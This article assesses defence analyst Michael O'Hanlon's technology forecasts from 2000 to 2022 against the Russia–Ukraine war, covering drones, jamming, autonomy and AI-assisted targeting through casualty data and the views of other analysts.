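# Michael O'Hanlon on drones and autonomy in the Russia–Ukraine war

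## Who is Michael O'Hanlon, and what did he forecast before 2022?

Michael O'Hanlon is an American defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. He has published forecasts of military technology since 2000. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he has also written and spoken about drones, jamming and military software in the war. His pre-invasion forecasts are useful for judging that commentary because they show what he expected of each technology.

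A drone is an uncrewed vehicle in the air, on land or at sea, steered by a person or by software. O'Hanlon mostly calls this class "robotics" in his forecasts. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or striking a target, without an operator's control at that moment. A drone can have a lot of autonomy or none. Electronic warfare means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio, navigation and sensor signals, and protecting one's own.

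O'Hanlon directs research in Brookings' foreign policy programme and holds its Philip H. Knight Chair in Defense and Strategy. According to his Brookings profile, *Michael O'Hanlon*, he studied physical sciences at Princeton, where he joined experimenters who tried and failed to disprove general relativity, and later taught physics in French as a Peace Corps volunteer in Congo. His doctorate is in public and international affairs. From 2021 to 2025 he sat on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, so for roughly the first three years of the full-scale war he was advising the department whose plans he was also writing about. He consulted for the firm Forum AI in spring 2026 but had stopped by April. His newest book, *To Dare Mighty Things* (2026), covers US defence strategy since the American Revolution.

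### The argument of the 1990s

A revolution in military affairs is a change in technology, organisation and tactics large enough to make earlier ways of fighting obsolete. In the 1990s many American strategists thought one was under way. Precision-guided bombs had achieved startling results in the 1991 Gulf War, and computing power was doubling every 18 to 24 months. Enthusiasts argued that other military technologies were starting to improve at a similar pace. They compared their own time with the 1930s and 1940s, the years of blitzkrieg, carrier warfare and the atomic bomb. Some wanted the United States to cut its overseas presence and combat units and spend the money on research and prototypes.

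O'Hanlon thought this was going too far. In the ChinaTalk interview *War in Taiwan*, he recalled hearing that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, but he remembered from graduate physics that light and radio waves travel only a few dozen metres through seawater, or perhaps 150 to 200 metres for blue and green light. He also heard that the Army would build tanks a quarter of the weight of the M1, which would survive by spotting and dodging enemy fire, and that land vehicles would drive at 125 miles per hour over rough ground by 2010. Nothing he knew about engines or armour supported these claims. He was worried because a military that dismantles working units to pay for a vision gives up real capability, and the vision might be wrong.

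O'Hanlon wrote *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000) to test such claims systematically. He revisited it in a 2018 paper, *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, where he remarked that "The So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs" would have been a better title for the book.

In a 2021 commentary for Defense News, he argued that the same overconfidence had influenced Donald Rumsfeld, as defence secretary, to send only a small invasion force to Iraq in 2003. He said it had also encouraged the belief in 1999 that NATO air power would easily intimidate Serbian militias in Kosovo. O'Hanlon acknowledged that bad political judgement caused much of the damage in both cases. But he argued that basic technical knowledge should have been enough warning in Kosovo, because pilots who stay above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences will struggle to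 find small units through the spring cloud of the Balkans.

### How he makes a forecast

He starts by dividing military technology into categories. The 2000 book used 29, in four groups: sensors; computers and communications; projectiles, propulsion and platforms (a platform is a vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries weapons); and other weapons. Going through all of them makes it harder to cherry-pick the exciting ones. He looks 20 years ahead because major weapons take about that long to develop, so much of what forces will field at the end of the period is already in a laboratory at the start.

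He then asks what physics allows. In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, his 2018 sequel to the book, O'Hanlon worked out how far a radar can detect objects before the curve of the Earth gets in the way. By the Pythagorean theorem, the distance to the horizon is roughly the square root of the Earth's diameter times the radar's height. The diameter is about 8,000 miles, so a radar $h$ miles up has a horizon about $90\sqrt{h}$ miles away. Radar on an aircraft nine miles up can therefore detect a ship up to about 270 miles away. Bending in the atmosphere can extend the range somewhat, but better electronics can't remove the limit.

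Where physics allows improvement, he reads the scientific and engineering literature to see how fast it is coming. For engines, he cited an expert's projection of gains of 2 to 5 percent in each of about a dozen elements. Finally, he takes his draft estimates to specialists, including some at several of the national weapons laboratories, and revises them.

Each category then gets one of three grades. "Moderate" means performance (speed, range, lethality and so on) might improve by a few percent, or at most a couple of tens of percent, over the 20 years. "High" means doing battlefield tasks far better, perhaps by 50 to 100 percent. "Revolutionary" means doing important tasks that nobody can now attempt.

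The grades are, as O'Hanlon said, "subjective and somewhat imprecise". By his own figures, a modern fighter engine might have twice the thrust of one from a generation earlier, yet he kept jet engines at moderate. The looseness of the top grade matters more. Elsewhere in the 2018 forecast, he defined revolutionary change as progress that makes old weapons and tactics obsolete while making new ones possible. That test is stricter because a machine can do something new without making anything old obsolete.

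### Marking his own homework

In 2000 O'Hanlon forecast how much 29 categories of technology would change. He graded only computer hardware and computer software as "revolutionary". Eight categories, including robotics, got "high", and the other 19 got "moderate". In 2018 he revised the grades to match what had happened.

| Category | Grade in 2000 | Revised grade in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware, computer software | Revolutionary | Revolutionary |
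| Robotics | High | Revolutionary |
| Radio communications, laser communications | High | Moderate |
| Chemical sensors, biological sensors | High | Moderate |
| Radio-frequency, nonlethal and biological weapons | High | Moderate |
| Missiles, radar and radio sensors | Moderate | High |
| Armour and 16 others | Moderate | Moderate |

He awarded himself an A-minus, "at the risk of provoking hecklers". He had earned it on the broad question, because he had predicted that most military technology would change slowly, and most of it did. His individual grades were less accurate. He left 19 of the 29 unchanged in his review, 17 of them "moderate", and revised all eight of his "high" grades. A forecaster who had written "moderate" 29 times would have matched 24 of the revised grades, but would have missed computers, the most important development. The method seems good at recognising mature technology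 but much weaker at predicting which of the more active fields, including the one that covered drones, will advance rapidly.

The new grade for robotics also doesn't quite fit what O'Hanlon wrote about it. By 2018 the Pentagon owned some 20,000 uncrewed vehicles, and he called how American forces used them remarkable. But he also described them as important in "niche areas" and wrote that they had generally not displaced earlier systems. Armed drones pass the test of doing something new, but hardly that of making older weapons obsolete.

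O'Hanlon says he missed them partly because he had looked at technologies one by one. Small, cheap processors went into many kinds of machines at once, and the combined effect was larger than one would expect from any single category. The rest of his explanation is that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American forces had every reason to experiment, because they needed to find and strike individual al-Qaida members and lives depended on doing it well. Even then, it took a push from outside the military. O'Hanlon told ChinaTalk that the Air Force was already flying uncrewed aircraft in the 1990s but preferred to leave weapons delivery to pilots, partly for cultural reasons. The CIA, which had particular jobs to do and no budget for a fleet of stealth aircraft, armed them with missiles.

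O'Hanlon also admitted that he had foreseen the computing power but not how carelessly armed forces would build hackable software into nearly everything they operate. He thought this might be the most consequential military development of the whole period. He added that nobody could be sure how bad the problem was, because no war between near-equal powers had tested it.

In both cases he blamed the difficulty of predicting whether a large organisation will combine several new technologies into a new way of fighting. Researchers' current projects give some idea of what will be possible in 20 years, but how an organisation will use it is much harder to predict, because that depends on bureaucratic politics, the enemy and how badly the organisation needs to change. During the same two decades, American forces were inventive with drones but negligent with software. His explanation is convincing,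 but his method has no step for dealing with this difficulty, and the 2018 sequel proceeds category by category, much as the book did.

### The forecast for 2020 to 2040

For the sequel, O'Hanlon kept his 29 categories and added ten: offensive cyber operations, the "internet of things", quantum computing, artificial intelligence and big data, battery-powered engines, satellites, chemical weapons, nanomaterials, 3D printing and human enhancement. Once a sceptic, he now wrote that the revolution in military affairs "may be back", and that the character of warfare would probably change significantly more than it had in the previous two decades. He expected computers and robotics to keep advancing quickly, joined by breakthroughs in AI. He left open whether these changes would add up to a revolution, which makes his main forecast hard to prove wrong. In Defense News in 2021, he was still wary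 of predicting anything on the scale of the Second World War. He argued that nuclear weapons would remain the ultimate deterrent, and that the age of precision strike and robotics was by most measures already about 30 years old.

O'Hanlon forecast a high chance of major breakthroughs in AI. His example was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trains software to pick out objects or people in images. Maven is an early case of AI-enabled targeting, the use of software that learns from data to find, identify or rank targets.

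He was more pessimistic about communications. He considered radio technology fairly mature and expected better computers to help radios hop between frequencies to escape interference, but he also expected the interference to get much worse. American forces had grown used to moving vast amounts of data around the battlefield because the Taliban and al-Qaida could not stop them, but an advanced enemy could. He thought a small unit might keep its own radios working and still lose contact with headquarters, and he mentioned that Army planners at Fort Benning were studying how a brigade might fight alone for an extended period. He noted that the Pentagon's research documents already ranked electronic warfare among the fastest-changing threats.

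O'Hanlon put the price of a drone that could fly for ten hours and 100 kilometres at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that of a quadcopter with a range of about a kilometre at hundreds of dollars. Armed forces could afford to use many of these at a time. He expected some to work as swarms, which share information and act together, and which could concentrate an attack wherever the defence was thinnest. Swarms might also attack parked aircraft, where even a small, precisely placed explosive charge can disable a wing or an engine or set off a much larger blast. Defenders might use swarms too, for instance to shield Seoul from North Korean artillery.

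O'Hanlon thought swarms would be hard to stop because, unless a defender can clear an entire zone, some drones will get through and can still operate as a weaker swarm. In 2018 he judged the existing defences underdeveloped. He expected vehicles to eventually carry lasers against drones and mortar rounds, and tests against quadcopters had gone well. But lasers have limited range and power, can destroy only so many targets per minute and work poorly in bad weather.

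At sea, he said, uncrewed surface boats could gather intelligence, clear mines and perhaps defend a spot against fast-attack craft. Underwater drones would hunt for mines and submarines. He said swarms of small robots in the water, like those on land and in the air, might carry weapons. Costs were also falling. An ocean glider priced at $100,000 had recently crossed the Atlantic, and he saw designs that might cut the price of underwater drones to a tenth of that.

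O'Hanlon expected tanks to change slowly. The main types of armour in wide use dated from the late twentieth century, and engines were improving gradually. Newer ideas involved intercepting a shot before it hit, with lasers or with systems like Israel's Trophy, which detects incoming fire with small radars on the vehicle. He thought munitions would improve roughly as fast as protection, citing stronger explosives and charges that focus their force in one direction.

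O'Hanlon's most contentious forecast was that some machines would be given the authority to decide for themselves when to use force. He expected this even though General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the United States had no plans to build a robot that could choose when to shoot and whom to kill, and might be about a decade from being able to. O'Hanlon thought combat would move so fast that commanders would be tempted to take the human out of the decision "in many cases". He called for careful ethical and legal oversight. He also thought restrictions might be desirable but would be difficult to negotiate, because Russia would probably oppose them.

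O'Hanlon (2022) repeated most of this in *Military Innovation and Technological Change* in January 2022, a month before the invasion. He changed "many cases" to "many tactical settings" and added a possible harbinger, the Israeli operation that killed an Iranian nuclear scientist in 2020 with a robotic vehicle and gun. He also returned to Selva's estimate, by then about five years old, and wrote that the robot that could decide whom to kill was "still close to a decade away".

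## How much does he think drones have changed the war on the ground?

By August 2026 O'Hanlon had come to think the war had "revolutionized the close fight", the combat at and near the front line. He said little about drones early on, and in the first two years after the invasion he explained the course of the war mainly in terms of soldiers and artillery shells.

### From 2022 to 2025

In May 2022, eleven weeks into the fighting, The Washington Times (2022) quoted O'Hanlon on Russia's heavy losses of armour. Ukrainian troops were destroying tanks with American Javelin missiles and with the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that carries laser-guided missiles and can cost as little as $1 million. O'Hanlon said that modern "kill chains", the steps from spotting a target to destroying it, made vehicles and convoys very vulnerable, "especially when positions/locations are fixed and/or foreseeable".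 He said that with modern weapons, of which drones were one kind, armies were getting to the point where "if we can see it, we can kill it". He advised armies to attack the enemy's command networks, stay off paved roads unless infantry on foot could protect them, and work harder to win control of the air early.

O'Hanlon visited Ukraine in September 2023 with General David Petraeus and then reviewed a new history of warfare that Petraeus had co-written. The review, *Conflict is One Part History, One Part Petraeus Memoir* in The Cipher Brief, doesn't mention drones, which means little by itself because it is mostly about Iraq and Afghanistan. But he also left drones out of *The Numbers Suggest Ukraine Can Sustain the Fight*, a Cipher Brief article on whether Ukraine would run out of soldiers, which he wrote with Alejandra Rocha of Brookings around the start of 2024. They thought Ukraine could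 keep fighting through the decade if it lowered the draft age and improved pay. To gauge its endurance, they compared the war with the First World War, in which each major power lost roughly ten times as many men a year and no major army started to break until the fourth year. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, had already argued in November 2023 that the fighting was bound to end in stalemate.

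O'Hanlon gave his own explanation of the deadlock on the Brookings podcast *Is Russia winning in Ukraine?* in February 2024. He said Russia was making four million artillery shells a year, roughly twice the output of the Western world, and had enough people to hold a 600-mile front. He mentioned drones once, as something Russia got from abroad along with ballistic missiles.

On 21 August 2025 he discussed drones twice, first as moderator of the Brookings event *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), about a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. He told the panel that many people looked at Ukraine and wondered why the United States kept half of its existing equipment. He called that view "probably an oversimplification" and left the panel to answer it.

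Later that day he and Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, discussed their plans for defending the country without NATO membership on a podcast, *Defending Ukraine Outside NATO with Michael O'Hanlon and Andriy Zagorodnyuk* (Soldatenko, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2025). Zagorodnyuk described "kill zones", strips of land that Ukrainian drone units watch and attack so constantly that Russian infantry can't cross them. He wanted to make them wider and deeper until Ukraine could largely stop fighting an infantry war.

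O'Hanlon said he liked the ideas and called Ukrainians "world-class innovators in battlefield use of drones", but he declined to comment on the specifics. His own plan, drawn up with Paul Stares, needed 800,000 to a million troops, including reserves. About half would hold the front line. Others would form a manoeuvre force to attack any Russian units breaking through, and the rest would protect cities and rear areas. He based the front-line number on the troops Ukraine already had there, who he thought were almost strong enough to hold. He said new technology might change that number in five, ten or 15 years, but for now planners had to use the data they had. So by 2025 he wasn't yet willing to count on drones to replace many soldiers.

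### The argument of August 2026

O'Hanlon went much further on 26 August 2026 in Defense & Aerospace Report's podcast *Brooking’s Michael O’Hanlon on Lessons from the Ukraine and Iran Wars* (2026), an interview with Vago Muradian. Five days later, the defence writer Robbin Laird summarised the interview in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (2026). Apart from a few quoted phrases, the argument is in Laird's words, and he was using the interview to support his own theories.

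In Laird's account, O'Hanlon argued that mass-produced drones had replaced artillery in the close fight. Almost nothing could move unobserved along the 600-mile front, and the tank was no longer the standard means of destroying the enemy there. But all of this depended on the front having stayed in place for years, which gave both sides time to cover it so densely with drones that anything larger than a soldier on foot was hard to move without getting hit. O'Hanlon expected drones to matter less where an attacker is free to move, because the defender can't place tens of thousands of FPV drones (small attack drones whose operator sees through the onboard camera) along every possible approach.

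A fixed line helps because an army can concentrate its drones along it, as some rough arithmetic shows. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) reported that Ukraine made and deployed four million drones in 2025, most of them small FPVs. Spread evenly over 600 miles, that is about 18 drones per mile per day. An army that had to guard three possible fronts of the same length would have about six per mile per day.

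The condition is close to the one O'Hanlon set in 2022, but he changed how much importance he gave to drones. The older wording is arguably better. In 2022 he was talking about convoys that were moving, or trying to, and were vulnerable because everyone knew which road they would take. A static front makes targets predictable, but so does a single bridge or a narrow road through a forest, and an army on the offensive has to use many of those. If "foreseeable" is the real condition, the revolution he described could reach well beyond trench lines.

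### What the casualty figures can show

Most current estimates attribute about four-fifths of casualties to drones. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, gave a range of 75 to 85 percent for the front-line zone in June 2026. The Kyiv Independent reported around 80 percent for the battlefield as a whole. According to Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's drone units make up 20 percent of its forces and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. The analyst Rob Lee told ChinaTalk that, during a visit to the front, he asked more than 15 battalion and brigade commanders, or their intelligence officers, what share of casualties drones cause. The most common answer was 80 percent, and answers ranged from 75 to 95 percent.

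These numbers agree with one another, but they may not be independent. Senior Ukrainian officials also cite 80 percent, and Lee warned against statistics with no clear source. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general who visited Ukraine in October 2025, wrote that much of the data comes from drone units, which are always looking for more resources. His paper, *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, was published by CSIS, a Washington research organisation.

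Even an accurate share wouldn't show that drones had replaced artillery. Lee said the two work together and are hard to separate. For example, artillery often destroys tree lines, and if a drone then kills a soldier who has lost his cover, the death is attributed to the drone. Drones have clearly taken over much of artillery's killing, but the figures don't show how well they would do it without the guns.

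Drones could reach 80 percent just by killing people shells used to kill, so it may be more useful to look at whether the balance of losses has shifted. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* estimates that Russia suffered nearly eight casualties for every Ukrainian one in the first half of 2026, up from two or three for much of the war, and attributes the rise in large part to Ukraine's drones. Russia was losing more than 30,000 people a month and recruiting roughly 27,000. In February 2024, O'Hanlon had put Russia's casualty rate only 50 percent above Ukraine's and concluded that a country with four times the population could endure it. If the newer estimate is even roughly right, that conclusion no longer looks safe, and drones have done more than replace shells. However, some of the shift may be due to Russia's high-casualty infantry assaults, and Russia has plenty of drones too.

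CSIS also published good evidence on movement. Ryan found that vehicles could barely move within 15 kilometres of the front, so infantry had to walk the last 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. A single armoured vehicle or gun could face dozens of attacks a day. But people on foot still got through. Russian soldiers advanced in teams of two to four, or alone under thermal blankets, which hide body heat from infrared cameras. They looked for gaps between Ukrainian positions, which could be up to a kilometre apart. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukrainian forces increasingly advance and resupply at night, in bad weather or under trees. So "almost nothing moves unseen" is about right for vehicles but too strong for infantry.

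### Did the front freeze first?

O'Hanlon attributes the effectiveness of drones to the static front. Salinas and LeVay (2026) make the same case in more detail in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* They borrow from the historian Jeremy Black, who wrote that the age of cavalry was really an age of bad infantry. Knights dominated medieval battlefields because the Roman state was no longer there to train and pay disciplined foot soldiers.

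Salinas and LeVay think something similar happened in Ukraine. In 2022 Russia tried manoeuvre warfare, which seeks advantage by moving forces quickly, and did it badly. Its columns outran their supplies, its tanks lacked infantry protection, and its air force gave the advance little sustained support. Russia then dug in, and drones flourished in the standoff that followed. Drone crews need safe launch sites and control posts. A well-led army that advanced fast with air support could overrun or bomb these sites, and drones would then be "deadly nuisances". In 2025 Salinas and LeVay had argued that drones were at the forefront of a military revolution, and they wrote the article partly to explain why they had changed their minds.

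The timing supports them. O'Hanlon said in February 2024 that Russia had been stuck holding 18 percent of Ukraine for more than a year, and he could explain this without drones. Ryan says the density of drones he saw in October 2025 had built up over three and a half years. But Russian incompetence can't be the whole explanation, because Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive also failed.

There is also good reason to think that drones now keep the front in place. Re: Russia (2025), an analysis site, argued that a "drone curtain" had cancelled out most of Russia's numerical advantage and largely removed heavy armour from the balance of power. It argued that Ukraine would probably have had no chance in a conventional war of infantry and tanks. Zagorodnyuk made the same point about kill zones in the discussion with O'Hanlon. An analysis in War on the Rocks gives drones a smaller role, attributing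 Ukraine's defence to large numbers of precise weapons combined with mines, prepared positions and artillery.

Both are probably true. The front seems to have stopped moving for older reasons, and drones then made it much harder to restart. This complicates O'Hanlon's condition, because it means drones can help keep a front static, as terrain or one side's bad generalship can. A war could begin with fast movement and freeze once enough drones arrived. Ryan asked how quickly armies elsewhere could build up the drone density he saw in Ukraine, and nobody knows.

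Zagorodnyuk described a new class of "mid-strike" drones that hit supply depots, command posts and reserves 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front. A defender with enough of these has even less need to guess the attacker's route and line it with FPVs in advance, because the drones can strike the fuel and ammunition the attacker needs on any route.

The front started to move a little in 2026, but by any ordinary standard it is still static. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February and made further gains in the spring. Horowitz and colleagues credited drones for much of this and called the front "fluid". But 78 square miles is well under one percent of the land Russia held, and the Atlantic Council also judged that little territory was changing hands. The gains do show that drones can help an attacker, in this case by destroying the radars and jammers that protected Russian troops.

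### A revolution, or an addition to older weapons?

In the 2025 discussion, Zagorodnyuk said that future historians would probably call the war a "military technical revolution". In his 2026 essay, he makes the full case that it is a revolution in military affairs. He counts new technology as a revolution only if it makes established ways of fighting stop working, so that armies that stick to them can no longer compete.

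His best example is air superiority. For decades, Western armies have assumed that if their aircraft control the sky, their ground forces can move freely. In Ukraine, an air force might drive away every enemy jet and still leave large numbers of small drones flying tens or hundreds of metres above the ground, able to watch and attack a tank column. If that is right, Salinas and LeVay can't rely on air power to restore manoeuvre. They could reply that aircraft would bomb the drone crews instead of chasing the drones. Russia never won control of the air, so the war hasn't tested either argument.

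He also cites cost and speed. Precise weapons used to be expensive and therefore scarce, but Ukraine now makes them by the million. Its Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into a shared picture, which can cut the time between finding a target and hitting it to minutes or even seconds. Units also modify their own drones within weeks, sometimes days.

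Zagorodnyuk wrote that the need for tanks and artillery doesn't count against him, because earlier revolutions didn't make every older weapon redundant either. What matters, he argued, is the mix of weapons that an army needs to win. He also rejected the claim that drones are just a poor country's substitute for an air force, pointing to Iranian drone attacks on American bases and allied infrastructure in the Middle East, which show that rich countries are vulnerable too. But bases and power stations don't move, so the example fits O'Hanlon's condition quite well and is little evidence of whether an army could advance under drone attack.

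Ryan argued in his CSIS paper that drones had complemented artillery, tanks and infantry without replacing any of them. Nearly every Ukrainian brigade has one or two drone battalions, but it also has three to five infantry battalions, because a drone can't hold ground. Defences against drones are improving fast, and Ryan suspected that the dominance drones achieved, particularly in 2022 and 2023, might not return. Casualty estimates from 2026 show little sign so far that this dominance has declined. His point about infantry holds up better, and it matches how O'Hanlon counted front-line troops in 2025.

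O'Hanlon's view falls somewhere between Ryan's and Zagorodnyuk's. He went further than Ryan on artillery, at least in Laird's summary, though Ryan could answer that artillery still has effects that don't show up in casualty counts. He agreed with Zagorodnyuk that drones have transformed fighting near the front, but not that they have transformed land warfare in general. By 2026 he seemed willing to call the change "revolutionary", the highest rating in his own forecasts, only where the front is static.

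Zagorodnyuk could answer that drones help make fronts static, so the exception may not last long once a war begins. O'Hanlon could reply that a short period of movement may be enough for an attacker to take a capital or cut off an army. The evidence to settle this doesn't exist yet because, as Salinas and LeVay point out, no two large forces equipped with drones have met on the move, before either had time to dig in.

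## What does the war show about jamming, autonomy and AI targeting, and did he foresee it?

Both armies work hard to cut the other side's FPV drones off from their pilots, because a drone is only useful while someone or something can steer it. The drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. If the noise reaching the drone is much stronger than the commands, the commands don't get through.

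In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 100 metres from the drone reaches it with a signal 10,000 times as strong as that of an equally powerful transmitter ten kilometres away. Hills and buildings may also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few seconds of the flight, when the pilot needs it most.

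CNAS, a Washington research organisation, judged in February 2024 that electronic warfare was the most effective way to stop drones. The Cipher Brief's *Learning from Ukraine* says American soldiers have never operated amid so much jamming, which affects navigation as well as communications. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles, a European policy site, better Russian satellite navigation equipment encouraged a shift towards "spoofing" (transmitting false coordinates) and sending corrupted data to overload receivers.

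### Cables and terminal guidance

Some drones avoid jamming by unwinding an optical fibre as they fly. Video and commands travel along it as light, which radio noise can't disturb, but the drone has to carry the spool and can't fly farther than the fibre's length. *Speed and Risk* (2026), an article on Ukrainian adaptation, describes a technician in central Ukraine showing a visitor the hollow core of a spool. He said his side used the space for electronics, while the Russians filled it with explosives.

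The other solution is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last stretch to its target. The pilot flies the drone close and selects a target on the screen, such as a truck. The software then follows the truck from one camera image to the next and steers towards it, so the drone can finish its flight without a link to the pilot. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that AI or autonomy becomes "vital" when jamming degrades or destroys communications.

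With a cable, a person can control the drone until impact, while terminal guidance removes the need for a person in the last few seconds. Jamming therefore pushes armies toward autonomy mainly where a cable is too short or too awkward to use.

### How far had autonomy gone by late 2026?

People were still making most of the important decisions. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian article on how jamming was forcing the development of AI drones, reported in June that pilots still flew Ukraine's drones by hand. Neural networks, a type of software that learns from examples, recognised objects and steered the last stretch of the flight. According to the article, full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily.

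In August, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) also called the cheap drones reshaping the war "semi-autonomous". A year earlier, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* had similarly found significant progress in partial autonomy, especially in the air, but described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions about whether to attack.

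An attack without infantry can still involve a lot of human control. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with drones and ground vehicles instead of infantry, but people steered the ground vehicles remotely.

Software also helps find targets before a drone takes off, and it can shorten that search while still leaving a person to decide whether to attack. Curtis Buzzard, an American general who led the US and NATO commands supporting Ukraine, made more than 30 trips there over two years. In *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, Buzzard (2026) described command posts that combined drones, electronic warfare, artillery, intelligence and data. Kasapoğlu (2026), in *Ukraine's Drone War*, went further and called the conflict a battle "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms", but he also counted human command among the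 things that made these operations so fast.

AI may make strikes much more accurate. Kirichenko (2025) reported that it had raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. At that rate, an army would need about five drones for every four hits, compared with eight to 13 before. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO (Part Three)* (2026) gave the same percentages, but dated the lower figure to the beginning of the war and the higher one to 2026. The two reports may share a source. Pilots and drones have also improved since 2022, so software probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

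These gains give both sides a reason to automate more. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worried that battlefield incentives would "completely push aside human targeting". The worry is reasonable. Once software can recognise a tank well enough to follow it, letting it search for one on its own is a fairly small technical step. Making sure that the tank is Russian, or that a soldier on foot isn't trying to surrender, is much harder.

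### What has O'Hanlon said about this since 2022?

He appears to have said very little. His clearest remarks on electronic warfare, which Laird only summarizes, come from the August 2026 interview and concern possible future wars. O'Hanlon discussed a war in the Baltics in which NATO counterattacked around the Russian flank amid heavy Russian electronic warfare and NATO jamming. He also suggested jamming the links from Chinese satellites in a war over Taiwan. On Ukraine itself, he probably came closest in 2022, when he advised attacking the enemy's command networks, which an army can do with jammers or bombs.

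O'Hanlon said on the podcast with Soldatenko and colleagues in August 2025 that the United States was trying to learn from Ukraine's "software, the networking, the communication systems" as well as its hardware. He was mostly passing on what former officials had said at the Brookings event earlier that day.

O'Hanlon doesn't seem to have given a view on how autonomous Ukraine's drones are, or on AI-enabled targeting there. Laird's summary includes nothing from him on either subject, and the publisher's description of his 2026 book, *To Dare Mighty Things*, doesn't mention drones, jamming or autonomy.

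O'Hanlon predicted in 2018, and again a month before the invasion, that some machines would get the authority to decide when to use force. The war is the best test of that prediction yet, so it is surprising that he doesn't appear to have said whether he thinks it is coming true.

### The 2018 forecast compared with the war

O'Hanlon reviewed his forecasts from 2000 after 18 years, but he doesn't seem to have graded his 2018 forecasts since the invasion. The verdicts in this table are therefore not his, and they are provisional because the 2018 forecasts run to 2040.

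| What O'Hanlon expected in 2018 | What had happened in Ukraine by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces use cheap drones in large numbers | Ukraine made about four million drones in 2025 | Borne out |
| Drones share information and attack as swarms | Pilots still fly drones by hand | Still open |
| Defences are weak, and some drones get through | Drones cause most casualties despite jamming and nets | Borne out |
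| Jamming disrupts communications and the flow of data | Jamming cuts drone links, but command posts still share a lot of data | Partly borne out |
| Armour improves slowly, and munitions roughly keep pace | Armour has changed slowly, but cheap drones destroy most of the tanks lost | Partly borne out |
| Small explosives disable parked aircraft | Small drones hit Russian bombers at their bases | Borne out |
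| Uncrewed boats gather intelligence, clear mines and defend locally | Ukraine uses them to sink warships | Missed |
| Speed pushes people out of many decisions to use force | Software steers the last stretch, but people still choose targets | Still open |

O'Hanlon's most accurate prediction was that within 20 years many countries would be able to attack parked aircraft with drones. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases in Operation Spider's Web, which reportedly took 18 months to prepare. According to Deseret News, Ukraine hid small drones in freight trucks and launched them near the bases, apparently destroying many long-range bombers. O'Hanlon hadn't mentioned trucks, which allowed short-range drones to reach bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine reportedly said the drones had operated autonomously, though this may only mean that software took over when a link failed.

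O'Hanlon was right that numbers would matter. "Mass is back," Horowitz said in CFR's February 2026 podcast *Autonomous Ukraine*. But O'Hanlon also expected drones to coordinate their attacks, and even a million drones wouldn't be a swarm if each had its own pilot.

Drone defences are weak partly because of their cost. The head of US Special Operations Command told Congress in April 2025 that American forces were using $2 million missiles to shoot down $10,000 drones. The Lowy Institute's *Uncrewed Systems and the Transformation of U.S. Warfighting Capacity* argues that new defences should cost about as much as the drones they stop, or less. Zagorodnyuk told Soldatenko and colleagues that Russia's Shahed long-range attack drones were still a "huge problem", which he expected Ukraine to solve with interceptor drones. O'Hanlon had expected vehicles to carry lasers to shoot down drones, which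 may still happen by 2040.

O'Hanlon's warning that an advanced enemy would disrupt the flow of data was too pessimistic in one respect. After nearly five years of fighting such an enemy under constant jamming, Ukrainian units still share data through the Delta software. Jamming has disrupted the links with individual drones more than the wider network.

In his 2018 forecast, O'Hanlon weighed armour's protection against munitions, but robotics, which he had put in a different category, changed the balance. By August 2025, according to CNAS (2025), Ukrainian drones accounted for 90 percent of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles. The drones didn't need a new type of explosive. The National Interest's *Drones Have Not Yet Killed Armored Warfare* explained that, in good flying conditions and without countermeasures, an attack drone could disable even a modern Western tank by striking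 it from above with a shaped charge, which concentrates a blast in one direction. O'Hanlon ended the forecast by saying that the key question would be how the separate technologies interacted and how armed forces used them, but his discussion of armour doesn't consider drones.

O'Hanlon's clearest failure was in not foreseeing how uncrewed boats would be used. He wrote that small robots in the water might carry weapons, but the jobs he listed for boats supported a larger fleet. Ukraine had almost no fleet, so it used uncrewed boats to attack Russia's. Zagorodnyuk said the Black Sea Fleet had suffered a "functional defeat". It still had ships and a headquarters, but it had retreated to the eastern Black Sea and could no longer operate effectively, while Ukrainian trade had returned to pre-war volumes. Ukrainian missiles also contributed to this. O'Hanlon was writing mainly about the US Navy,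 which had less reason to attack ships with uncrewed boats because it has many other ways to sink them.

### Did he foresee the push towards autonomy?

O'Hanlon predicted both severe jamming and more autonomy, but he didn't connect them. He expected machines to take over decisions from people because combat would become too fast for humans. In Ukraine, the main reason for adding autonomy so far has been broken radio links.

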